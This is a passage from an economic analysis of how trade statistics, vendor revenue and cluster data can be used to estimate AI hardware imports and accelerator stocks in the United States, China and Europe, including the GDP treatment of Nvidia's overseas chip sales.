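| Add TPUs and Trainium | 89 | 132 | 190 |

The American share of the hardware is the least well-supported number in the table. Carpinelli and colleagues write that most estimates put about half of the world's data center capacity in the United States. The share for AI hardware may be higher, because that figure includes ordinary data centers and American companies have led the AI boom. Taiwan sent 78.9% of its server exports to the United States in 2024, but some of those servers later left, so the American share may be lower than that. The middle value of 65% is a guess between the two figures.

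The amount server makers add to the price is better documented. It is 25% in the illustrative price chain and 38% in one cost estimate for an eight-GPU H100 server. Both figures can include networking parts inside the server, which Nvidia books separately from compute. Network switches shipped separately are missing from both sides of the comparison, since customs does not classify them as computers.

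When a company finishes servers in the United States, the imported boards are valued at roughly Nvidia's price, without the server maker's additions. The table's assumed upper limit for the share of American machines finished this way is a fifth, and even that share hardly changes the result.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in selling accelerators to other companies, earned about $6 billion from accelerators in the four quarters to September 2025, according to You and colleagues. Google spent an estimated $11 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025. Amazon received about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year at roughly $4,000 each, or about $4.4 billion in total. Because these custom chips are cheap, the CPUs, boards and cooling around them make up a larger share of a server's price. The table therefore adds 25% to 100% to the chips' cost, with a central value of 50%.

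The result also depends on the delay between sale and import. If servers arrived as soon as Nvidia booked the revenue, the matching period would run from February 2025 to January 2026. UBS's forecasts imply compute revenue of roughly $50 billion in the last quarter of that period, against $32 billion a year earlier. Using this later period would raise the middle estimate by about $15 billion.

Chips that Nvidia has made but not sold complicate this comparison less, since they normally appear in neither its revenue nor American imports, but they can be worth a lot. Epoch AI's study of chip components lists Nvidia inventory of $21.4 billion at production cost in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished products. At the illustrative ratio of a $40,000 sale price to a $10,000 production cost, the finished products would sell for about $35 billion.

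### Comparing the two sides

*U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025* (U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) reports that the United States imported $218.2 billion of computers and $143.3 billion of computer accessories in 2025, and exported $44.8 billion and $56.0 billion, respectively. Subtracting exports, which avoids counting GPUs twice when they travel through Mexico, leaves net imports of $260.6 billion.

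Much of that is laptops, office computers and ordinary servers. Charts in Epoch AI's study show American computer imports of around $150 billion a year and exports of around $50 billion before 2024, so net imports were about $100 billion a year before most of the boom. If trade in ordinary computers stayed at that level, AI hardware accounted for about $161 billion of net imports in 2025.

A different baseline gives a similar answer. Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* reports that imports of large computers had reached an annual rate of $235 billion, up 227% from before ChatGPT's launch, and that imports of parts had doubled to $67 billion. Together they had risen by about $197 billion, or $146 billion after subtracting the $51 billion rise in exports.

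| Billions of dollars | Expected from vendor revenue | Net imports above the old level |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 77 | 49 |
| 2025 | 132 | 161 |
| Both years | 209 | 209 |

For 2025, the trade figure is 22% higher than the middle estimate from revenue, but well inside that estimate's range of $89 billion to $190 billion. The two figures are similar in scale, but the comparison is too imprecise to confirm either to within 20%. Raising the American share of Nvidia's hardware from 65% to 79% would add about $24 billion to the revenue estimate and close most of the $29 billion gap.

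The 2024 estimate uses the same middle assumptions and a rough figure of $15 billion for Nvidia's compute revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2024. The trade figure for 2024 is 36% too low. The errors in the two years cancel out. The exact match is luck, but a shortfall in 2024 followed by an excess in 2025 is plausible. If servers took longer than two months to arrive, some of the hardware expected in 2024 would have entered in 2025. Companies also bought ordinary computers early in 2025 to avoid tariffs, which raised that year's imports. In 2024, the United States recorded $7 billion less than Taiwan did under the three server codes, which could explain a quarter of that year's shortfall.

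If net imports stayed far below the value expected from vendor revenue, vendors' customers might be installing more hardware abroad than analysts assume, Nvidia might be importing chips at cost, or importers might be declaring servers under other codes. If net imports stayed far above that value, the likely causes would be more expensive memory and ordinary servers, or custom chips that analysts had undercounted.

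Many important errors would still be too small to notice. The overestimate of Amazon's chips was 1.1 million units, which at $4,000 each would have cost only $4.4 billion, about 1% of a year's gross imports of computers and accessories. Smuggling would also be hard to see, since Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips comes to about $14 billion at $30,000 each, spread over several years. By comparison, changing the American share by ten percentage points moves the 2025 estimate by $20 billion.

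### Why Nvidia's profit is missing from GDP

Import data also feed into gross domestic product (GDP), where the price chain causes a different problem. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding domestic spending and exports and subtracting imports, so that foreign production does not count as American. In Epoch AI's example, an American company spends $50,000 per chip on a server, and all of it counts as an import. The spending and the import cancel out, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP.

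Yet $30,000 of the price is value that Nvidia added by designing the chip, mostly in the United States. It should appear as an American export, because Nvidia sold the chip to a foreign server maker:

| Per chip | What GDP should include | What GDP includes |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic spending | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total | +$30,000 | 0 |

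The sale does not appear as a US goods export because the chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it. It does not appear as an export of intellectual property either, because TSMC does not pay Nvidia for its designs. The statistics have a category for goods that companies buy and resell abroad, but it only covers goods resold in the same condition, and Nvidia buys silicon dies and sells packaged chips.

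BEA, which calculates American GDP, told Epoch AI that customs documents do not contain the information needed to record such sales. Epoch AI estimates that the omission lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. If Nvidia keeps growing at the same rate, the error could approach two percentage points by the end of 2028. Carpinelli and colleagues had warned in January 2026 that official figures might miss American income from hardware made abroad.

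Epoch AI first noticed the problem because American investment in computing equipment and net computer imports matched so closely, at about $400 billion a year each. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, measure this dependence with a net import share:

net import share = (imports − exports) / investment

Epoch AI's figures give an import share of about 100% for computing equipment. Fiori and colleagues find that about 90% of high-tech equipment, a broader group, comes from abroad. These shares measure how much equipment was shipped from abroad, not who earned the money. In the price chain, foreign companies earn only $20,000 of the $50,000 import, or 40%. A 100% share also does not mean American businesses import every computer they buy, because imports include laptops for households, which the investment figure leaves out.

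Import values used to count machines should include Nvidia's profit, because the server price they are divided by includes it too. Subtracting $30,000 of "American" value from each $50,000 chip while still dividing by the full server price would undercount the machines by 60%.

A future correction to GDP could confuse hardware counts based on trade data. International guidelines published in 2025 recommend treating companies like Nvidia as manufacturers and recording their overseas sales as exports. In one of Epoch AI's examples, Nvidia pays TSMC $20,000 for a chip and sells it to a server maker in Mexico for $50,000. Under the recommended method, the United States would record an import from Taiwan and an export to Mexico, even though the chip never entered the United States. An analyst who subtracted that export from American imports would remove hardware that never left the country. The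 Census Bureau's customs-based tables follow physical movements, so they would still be the right source for counting machines.

### Forecasting Nvidia's revenue from Taiwan's exports

Investors also use trade flows to estimate vendor revenue. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, regularly compares Nvidia's data center revenue with Taiwan's exports of computers other than laptops. Taiwan publishes its figures within days of the end of each month, while Nvidia reports quarterly, several weeks after the quarter ends.

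Saleem, in *UBS*, describes an April 2025 forecast by Arcuri, a UBS analyst. Taiwan had exported $9.97 billion of these computers in February and $12.03 billion in March. April normally accounts for 36% of the February-to-April total, so Arcuri divided the $22.0 billion by 0.64 and projected about $34 billion of exports for Nvidia's quarter, 58% more than in the previous quarter. UBS's model had Nvidia's data center revenue growing by only 18%, and Arcuri cautioned that it was unclear how many of the exports were early purchases to avoid tariffs.

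The caution was justified, because the export projection was good but was a poor guide to Nvidia's sales. Later UBS figures imply that exports for the quarter were about $35 billion, close to the projection. Nvidia's data center revenue grew only 10%, to about $39 billion, judging by the 92% increase to $75.2 billion that it reported a year later (*Nvidia Posts Record Revenue but Stock Stalls* (2026) gives the growth rate). A US ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that April also hurt its revenue.

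*UBS Reiterates Buy on NVIDIA (NVDA) with $205 Target* (Ahmed, 2025) reports that in October 2025, Arcuri's method pointed to export growth of about 20% for the quarter, in line with the 22% growth UBS expected from Nvidia. This time the export projection itself was too low. Exports jumped from $14.1 billion in September to $22.2 billion in October, and the quarter's growth was about 33%.

*Taiwan Export Data Signals Potential Upside for Nvidia (NVDA)* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Taiwan's exports reached $66.2 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2026. They had tripled in a year, while Nvidia's data center revenue took five quarters to double. Exports equaled about 60% of that revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025, but the two were nearly equal over the next nine months, when exports totaled $128 billion and revenue $131 billion.

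The price chain explains some of this change. When factories in Taiwan export finished servers instead of boards, the export value per chip rises by 25%, from about $40,000 to $50,000, while Nvidia's revenue stays the same. But the ratio rose by more than 60%. Early purchases and delays between sale and export probably contributed, as did hardware that used to leave Taiwan as computer parts, which UBS's category appears to exclude. *UBS maintains buy rating and $185 target on NVIDIA shares* reports UBS's warning that growth in the two series had sometimes differed by around 15 percentage points. The difference was about 50 points in the April 2025 quarter.

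A weak month for exports can be just as misleading. Taiwan's exports fell 28% from March to April 2026, according to AllMind's *Wall Street sets Nvidia stock price target for next 12 months*, and ING (2026) attributed the slower annual growth mostly to computers. UBS rightly remained optimistic about Nvidia, which reported record revenue of $81.6 billion for the quarter ending that month and forecast $91 billion for the next.

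Taiwanese companies' revenue reports can help to interpret such a month. Listed companies there publish each month's revenue by about the 10th of the following month, and Culpium's *Tracking the AI Compute Rollout With Taiwan Monthly Data* uses these reports to follow AI hardware. If server makers' revenue rises while Taiwan's exports fall, their factories in Mexico or the United States may be shipping more of the machines.

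Trade data have been better at showing why a vendor's revenue is growing. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) found that the value of world memory exports was at a record in April 2026, but their volume was about the same as a year earlier, so memory makers were earning more mainly because prices had risen. The method works for memory because the trade data include a usable measure of volume. A similar comparison for AI servers would need a count of accelerators, which customs declarations do not contain.

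## From net imports to an estimate of a country's stock

Customs declarations do not count accelerators, so an analyst who wants to know how many stayed in a country has to calculate the number. For a single year, the formula is

accelerators added = (imports − exports + domestic output) × AI share ÷ value per accelerator

The installed stock is the sum of each year's net imports, minus the accelerators that owners have retired or not yet switched on. Trade data cannot provide either number.

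### The five terms

**Imports and exports** come from customs statistics. Exports have to include re-exports, or hardware that travels through Mexico and back would be counted twice. BEA's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services* (2026) states that companies do not file all the required documents, particularly for exports. Missing export records make net imports look too high.

**Domestic output** is the value of home production not already counted in imports. If a factory in Texas builds imported GPU boards into servers, the import figures already include the boards, so domestic output should include only the value of the factory's own work and local parts. Omitting domestic output causes an error even when all the servers are exported, because the formula then subtracts exported value that it never added.

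For the United States, the domestic production term is still small. Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* finds that China's share of American computer imports fell from 51% in 2020 to 4% in 2025, and that the production moved to Taiwan, Mexico and Vietnam instead of the United States. The group campaigns for American manufacturing, but the import figures support this finding.

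**The AI share** has no official source. As in the comparison with vendor revenue, an analyst can assume a level for ordinary computers and treat the rest as AI hardware:

AI share = 1 − ordinary computers ÷ (imports − exports + domestic output)

The level assumed there was $100 billion a year, but some of that was already AI hardware. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped 500,000 H100s in 2023, and the servers containing them would have cost about $17 billion. If 65% of those servers went to the United States, they account for $11 billion of the total, so the level for ordinary computers should be closer to $90 billion.

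**Value per accelerator** is the whole-machine price per chip. The example below uses $30,000 for 2024, when most machines contained H100s or H200s, and $40,000 for 2025, when Blackwell racks took over. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware for xAI's Colossus, the largest known AI cluster in March 2025, cost $7 billion for 200,000 H100s and H200s, or $35,000 per chip. This is a little above the 2024 price assumed here, but the paper describes its cost estimates as accurate only to within a factor of about three.

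### A worked example for the United States

The import and export figures are BEA's totals for computers and computer accessories. These categories are much broader than the three server codes, under which the United States imported only $128 billion in 2024. For domestic output, the example assumes that American factories finished a tenth of the AI machines and added 25% to the value of the imported parts.

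| Billions of dollars, except as noted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | 217.4 | 361.5 |
| Exports, including re-exports | 68.6 | 100.9 |
| Domestic output | 1 | 3 |
| Imports − exports + domestic output | 149.8 | 263.6 |
| AI share, with ordinary computers at $100 billion | 33% | 62% |
| AI hardware | 49.8 | 163.6 |
| Value per accelerator | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Accelerators added | 1.7 million | 4.1 million |

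The two years total about 5.8 million accelerators. Other evidence suggests that the AI hardware value for 2025 is plausible. Horwich reports that American imports of the products on Waugh's AI list were worth $379 billion that year. About half of that was computer hardware, or $190 billion before subtracting exports.

The next table varies one term at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The ranges are judgments. The 5% for imports lies between the 3% and 7% by which American and Taiwanese records differ, and the export range allows for up to a tenth of exports going unrecorded.

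| Term | Range tried | 2024, millions | 2025, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | 5% lower or higher | 1.3–2.0 | 3.6–4.5 |
| Exports | Up to 10% higher | 1.4–1.7 | 3.8–4.1 |
| Domestic output | None, or a fifth of machines finished at home | 1.6–1.7 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Ordinary computers | $80–120 billion | 1.0–2.3 | 3.6–4.6 |
| Value per accelerator | $25,000–35,000 (2024), $30,000–50,000 (2025) | 1.4–2.0 | 3.3–5.5 |
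| All five, if the errors are independent | | 0.8–2.5 | 3.0–5.6 |

The last row combines the errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a narrower range than adding them, since five independent errors are unlikely to all be at their largest in the same direction. If they were, the range for 2025 would be 2.3 to 6.9 million.

In 2024 the largest source of error was the assumed value of ordinary computers, which is subtracted from net imports. A $20 billion error is a fifth of that assumed value but 40% of the value left for AI hardware. By 2025 the same error was 12% of the remainder, and the price had become the largest source of error. If net imports reach $450 billion in 2026, a $20 billion error will be about 6% of the remainder.

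Errors in different years are less likely to be independent. An analyst who sets the level of ordinary computers too high in one year will probably do so in the next. Adding the two years' low ends together, and their high ends together, gives a range of 3.8 to 8.1 million accelerators.

The ranges also leave out cheap custom chips. If servers with Amazon's 1.1 million Trainium2 chips cost $6,000 per chip in 2025, the formula counts them as 165,000 accelerators at $40,000 each and misses more than 900,000 chips. Adding custom chips separately, from the company's own figures, is better than looking for an average price for all accelerators.

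### Yearly changes and absolute counts

The formula is more reliable for changes from one year to the next than for totals. In the example, the value of AI hardware added rose by $114 billion between 2024 and 2025. That increase is the same whether ordinary computers are worth $80 billion, $100 billion or $120 billion a year, as long as the figure is the same in both years. Consistent reporting errors also distort changes less than totals.

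But the level of ordinary trade changes. American imports under the three server codes fell from $82 billion in 2022 to $74 billion in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*, even though companies were buying more AI hardware. Imports of ordinary servers and parts must therefore have fallen by more than $8 billion.

It also helps if most of the hardware arrives by one route. An analyst can then check the imports against the exporter's records and choose a price that fits the product, such as the price of a complete rack for shipments from Taiwan. A change of route breaks the series, for example when imports of racks from Mexico are replaced by imports of trays bound for Texas.

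### Comparing imports with recorded clusters

In the Federal Reserve data, De Soyres and colleagues compare imports under the three server codes with the computing capacity of known AI clusters, which is closer to a physical count. Epoch AI compiles the capacity figures from public reports. They are in quintillions (10¹⁸) of 16-bit operations per second, and an H100 performs about 0.001 quintillion per second.

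| | United States | China and Hong Kong | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports in 2024, billions of dollars | 127.6 | 98.1 | 36.7 |
| Increase in imports over 2023, billions of dollars | 53.8 | 40.5 | 6.1 |
| Recorded capacity added in 2024, quintillions | 671 | 295 | 26 |

(The capacity figures in the middle column are for China.)

American imports were 1.3 times as high as those of China and Hong Kong, but the United States added 2.3 times as much recorded capacity. The mismatch with the European Union is much larger, with American imports 3.5 times as high and added recorded capacity 26 times as high.

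Much of the European gap comes from imports of ordinary computers. The European Union was already importing $31 billion under these codes in 2023, so most of its 2024 total was probably not for AI. Comparing only the increase in imports raises the American lead from 3.5 times to 8.9 times. The rest of the gap may be chance, because Europe's recorded additions are so small that one more cluster an eighth the size of Colossus would have doubled them.

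The same adjustment does nothing for China. Measured by the increase in imports, the American lead is still 1.3 times.

### Why China's imports look too large

China imports boards and parts, builds them into computers and exports the computers. In the Federal Reserve data, these exports averaged 0.43% of GDP for China and Hong Kong in 2024, or roughly $80 billion on a combined GDP of about $19 trillion. Subtracting these exports from imports leaves net imports of only about $18 billion.

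No US export figure matches the three codes exactly. In BEA's broader categories, exports were 32% of imports in 2024. Applying that rate to the three codes gives net imports of about $87 billion, which widens the American lead from 1.3 times to almost five times.

The figure for China's net imports is unreliable because it is a small difference between two large flows. An error of up to 10% in the $80 billion export figure would put net imports anywhere from $10 billion to $26 billion, and the American lead anywhere from about three to nine times. Any country with a large electronics industry has this problem. Its exports also include many locally made goods, so domestic output is no longer a small correction.

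Trade between Hong Kong and the mainland can also inflate the gross figure. A server that goes from Taiwan to Hong Kong and then to Shenzhen counts as an import in both places. De Soyres and colleagues do not mention removing such trade from their combined series. Subtracting exports corrects the double counting if the exports include Hong Kong's shipments to the mainland.

China also got less computing power for its money. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls, has one seventh of the H100's raw computing power, according to Pilz and colleagues, but in 2024 it cost a little under half as much. A dollar spent on H20s therefore bought about a third as many operations per second. This affects a comparison with cluster capacity much more than a count of accelerators, where each H20 is one chip. Raw power also understates the H20's usefulness, because its fast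 memory lets it perform about as well as an H100 on some tasks that involve running trained models.

### How complete the cluster data are

The recorded clusters are a poor basis for comparison, because Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data set covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI cluster capacity. De Soyres and colleagues treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. The data set contained only 3% of the Nvidia Hopper chips attributed to ByteDance, none of Tencent's, and none of roughly one million H20s in China.

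Yet coverage of China as a whole was not obviously worse than elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues compared their total for China with one from the market research firm IDC and again found coverage of 10% to 20%. The data include some Chinese clusters with a reported performance but no chip type, so a few of the missing H20s may be in those clusters.

De Soyres and colleagues used a later version of the data, which records much more Chinese capacity:

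| Chinese capacity, quintillions | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | 42 | 146 | 104 |
| Later version used by de Soyres and colleagues | 55 | 349 | 295 |
| IDC's estimate for the whole country | 417 | 725 | 308 |

In the later version, the recorded clusters cover 13% of IDC's total for 2023 and 48% of its total for 2024. Part of the recorded growth must therefore come from better coverage rather than new machines. With the earlier Chinese figures and the same American figure, the United States would have added 6.5 times as much capacity as China instead of 2.3 times.

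The true American lead in 2024 was probably larger than 2.3 times. The data set covers an estimated 20% to 37% of all H100s and H200s. If it covers the same share of American additions, the United States added 1,800 to 3,400 quintillion operations per second, or six to 11 times IDC's figure for China. IDC may have missed a lot of Chinese capacity, but even doubling its figure leaves a lead of about three to five times. Despite their faults, net imports fit a lead of that size better than gross imports do.

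The same correction implies that the United States added the equivalent of 1.8 to 3.4 million H100s in 2024. The formula gives 1.7 million accelerators, with a range of 0.8 to 2.5 million, so its central estimate for that year is probably too low. The comparison with vendor revenue also suggested that the 2024 trade figure was too low.

Cluster data are even less useful for following China in 2025. China and Hong Kong imported $80 billion under the three codes from January to July, 70% more than a year earlier, but recorded Chinese capacity grew by only 10 quintillion. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports figures from a Chinese industry conference that put the national total at 788 quintillion by June, 63 quintillion more than IDC's figure for the end of 2024, though the two totals may use different definitions. Hardly any of the import surge appears in the recorded clusters,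 and these data don't show how much of it was AI hardware, stockpiled parts or goods for export.

### Accelerators made in China

Accelerators that Huawei makes and sells in China leave no import record. If China imported 100,000 accelerators in a year and made another 100,000, an estimate from trade data alone would include only half of them. If local chips replaced imported ones, imports would fall while the stock kept growing. China and Hong Kong's imports under the three codes fell from $18.7 billion in March 2025 to $9.4 billion in July, but the trade data cannot show whether Chinese chips replaced any of the missing imports.

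Trade statistics do record lawfully imported components. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026 and expects the company to use stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory as well as Chinese supplies. Lawful memory imports appear under a code for memory chips, outside the three server codes. Analysts could use them to set a rough ceiling on the number of accelerators if they knew how much memory was in stock and how much each chip needed.

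Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and only about 1% a year through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese memory. Leaving Huawei out therefore makes little difference to a world total, but much more to an estimate for China, which gets only a small part of Nvidia's output. Huawei's output is also a larger fraction of Nvidia's when measured in chips rather than computing power, because each Huawei chip is less powerful.

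For China, it is best to estimate domestic output in chips and add it after dividing the value of net imports by a price per chip, because dividing the value of Huawei servers by an Nvidia price would give the wrong number. Smuggled chips that no one declared also have to be added separately. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's computing power.

### Computing power rented abroad

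A server in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents is part of Malaysia's installed stock, but estimates of how much computing power a country can use often count such a server toward the renter's country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including an estimate of what Chinese companies can use through Western cloud services. Comparing that total with Chinese imports would make the trade data look less complete than they are.

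A second ChinaTalk estimate started from the workloads of Chinese AI companies and reached 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their numbers beforehand, but the second relied heavily on guesswork and warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Subtracting rented compute would make such totals comparable with imports, but its size is almost unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper end is more than three times ChinaTalk's total for China.

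The same source attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 to cloud providers with headquarters in the United States. This figure is based on ownership and would overstate the stock in the United States, because these companies also run data centers in Europe and Asia. Trade data have an advantage here because a server that Microsoft ships to Ireland should appear in Irish imports, whoever owns or rents it.
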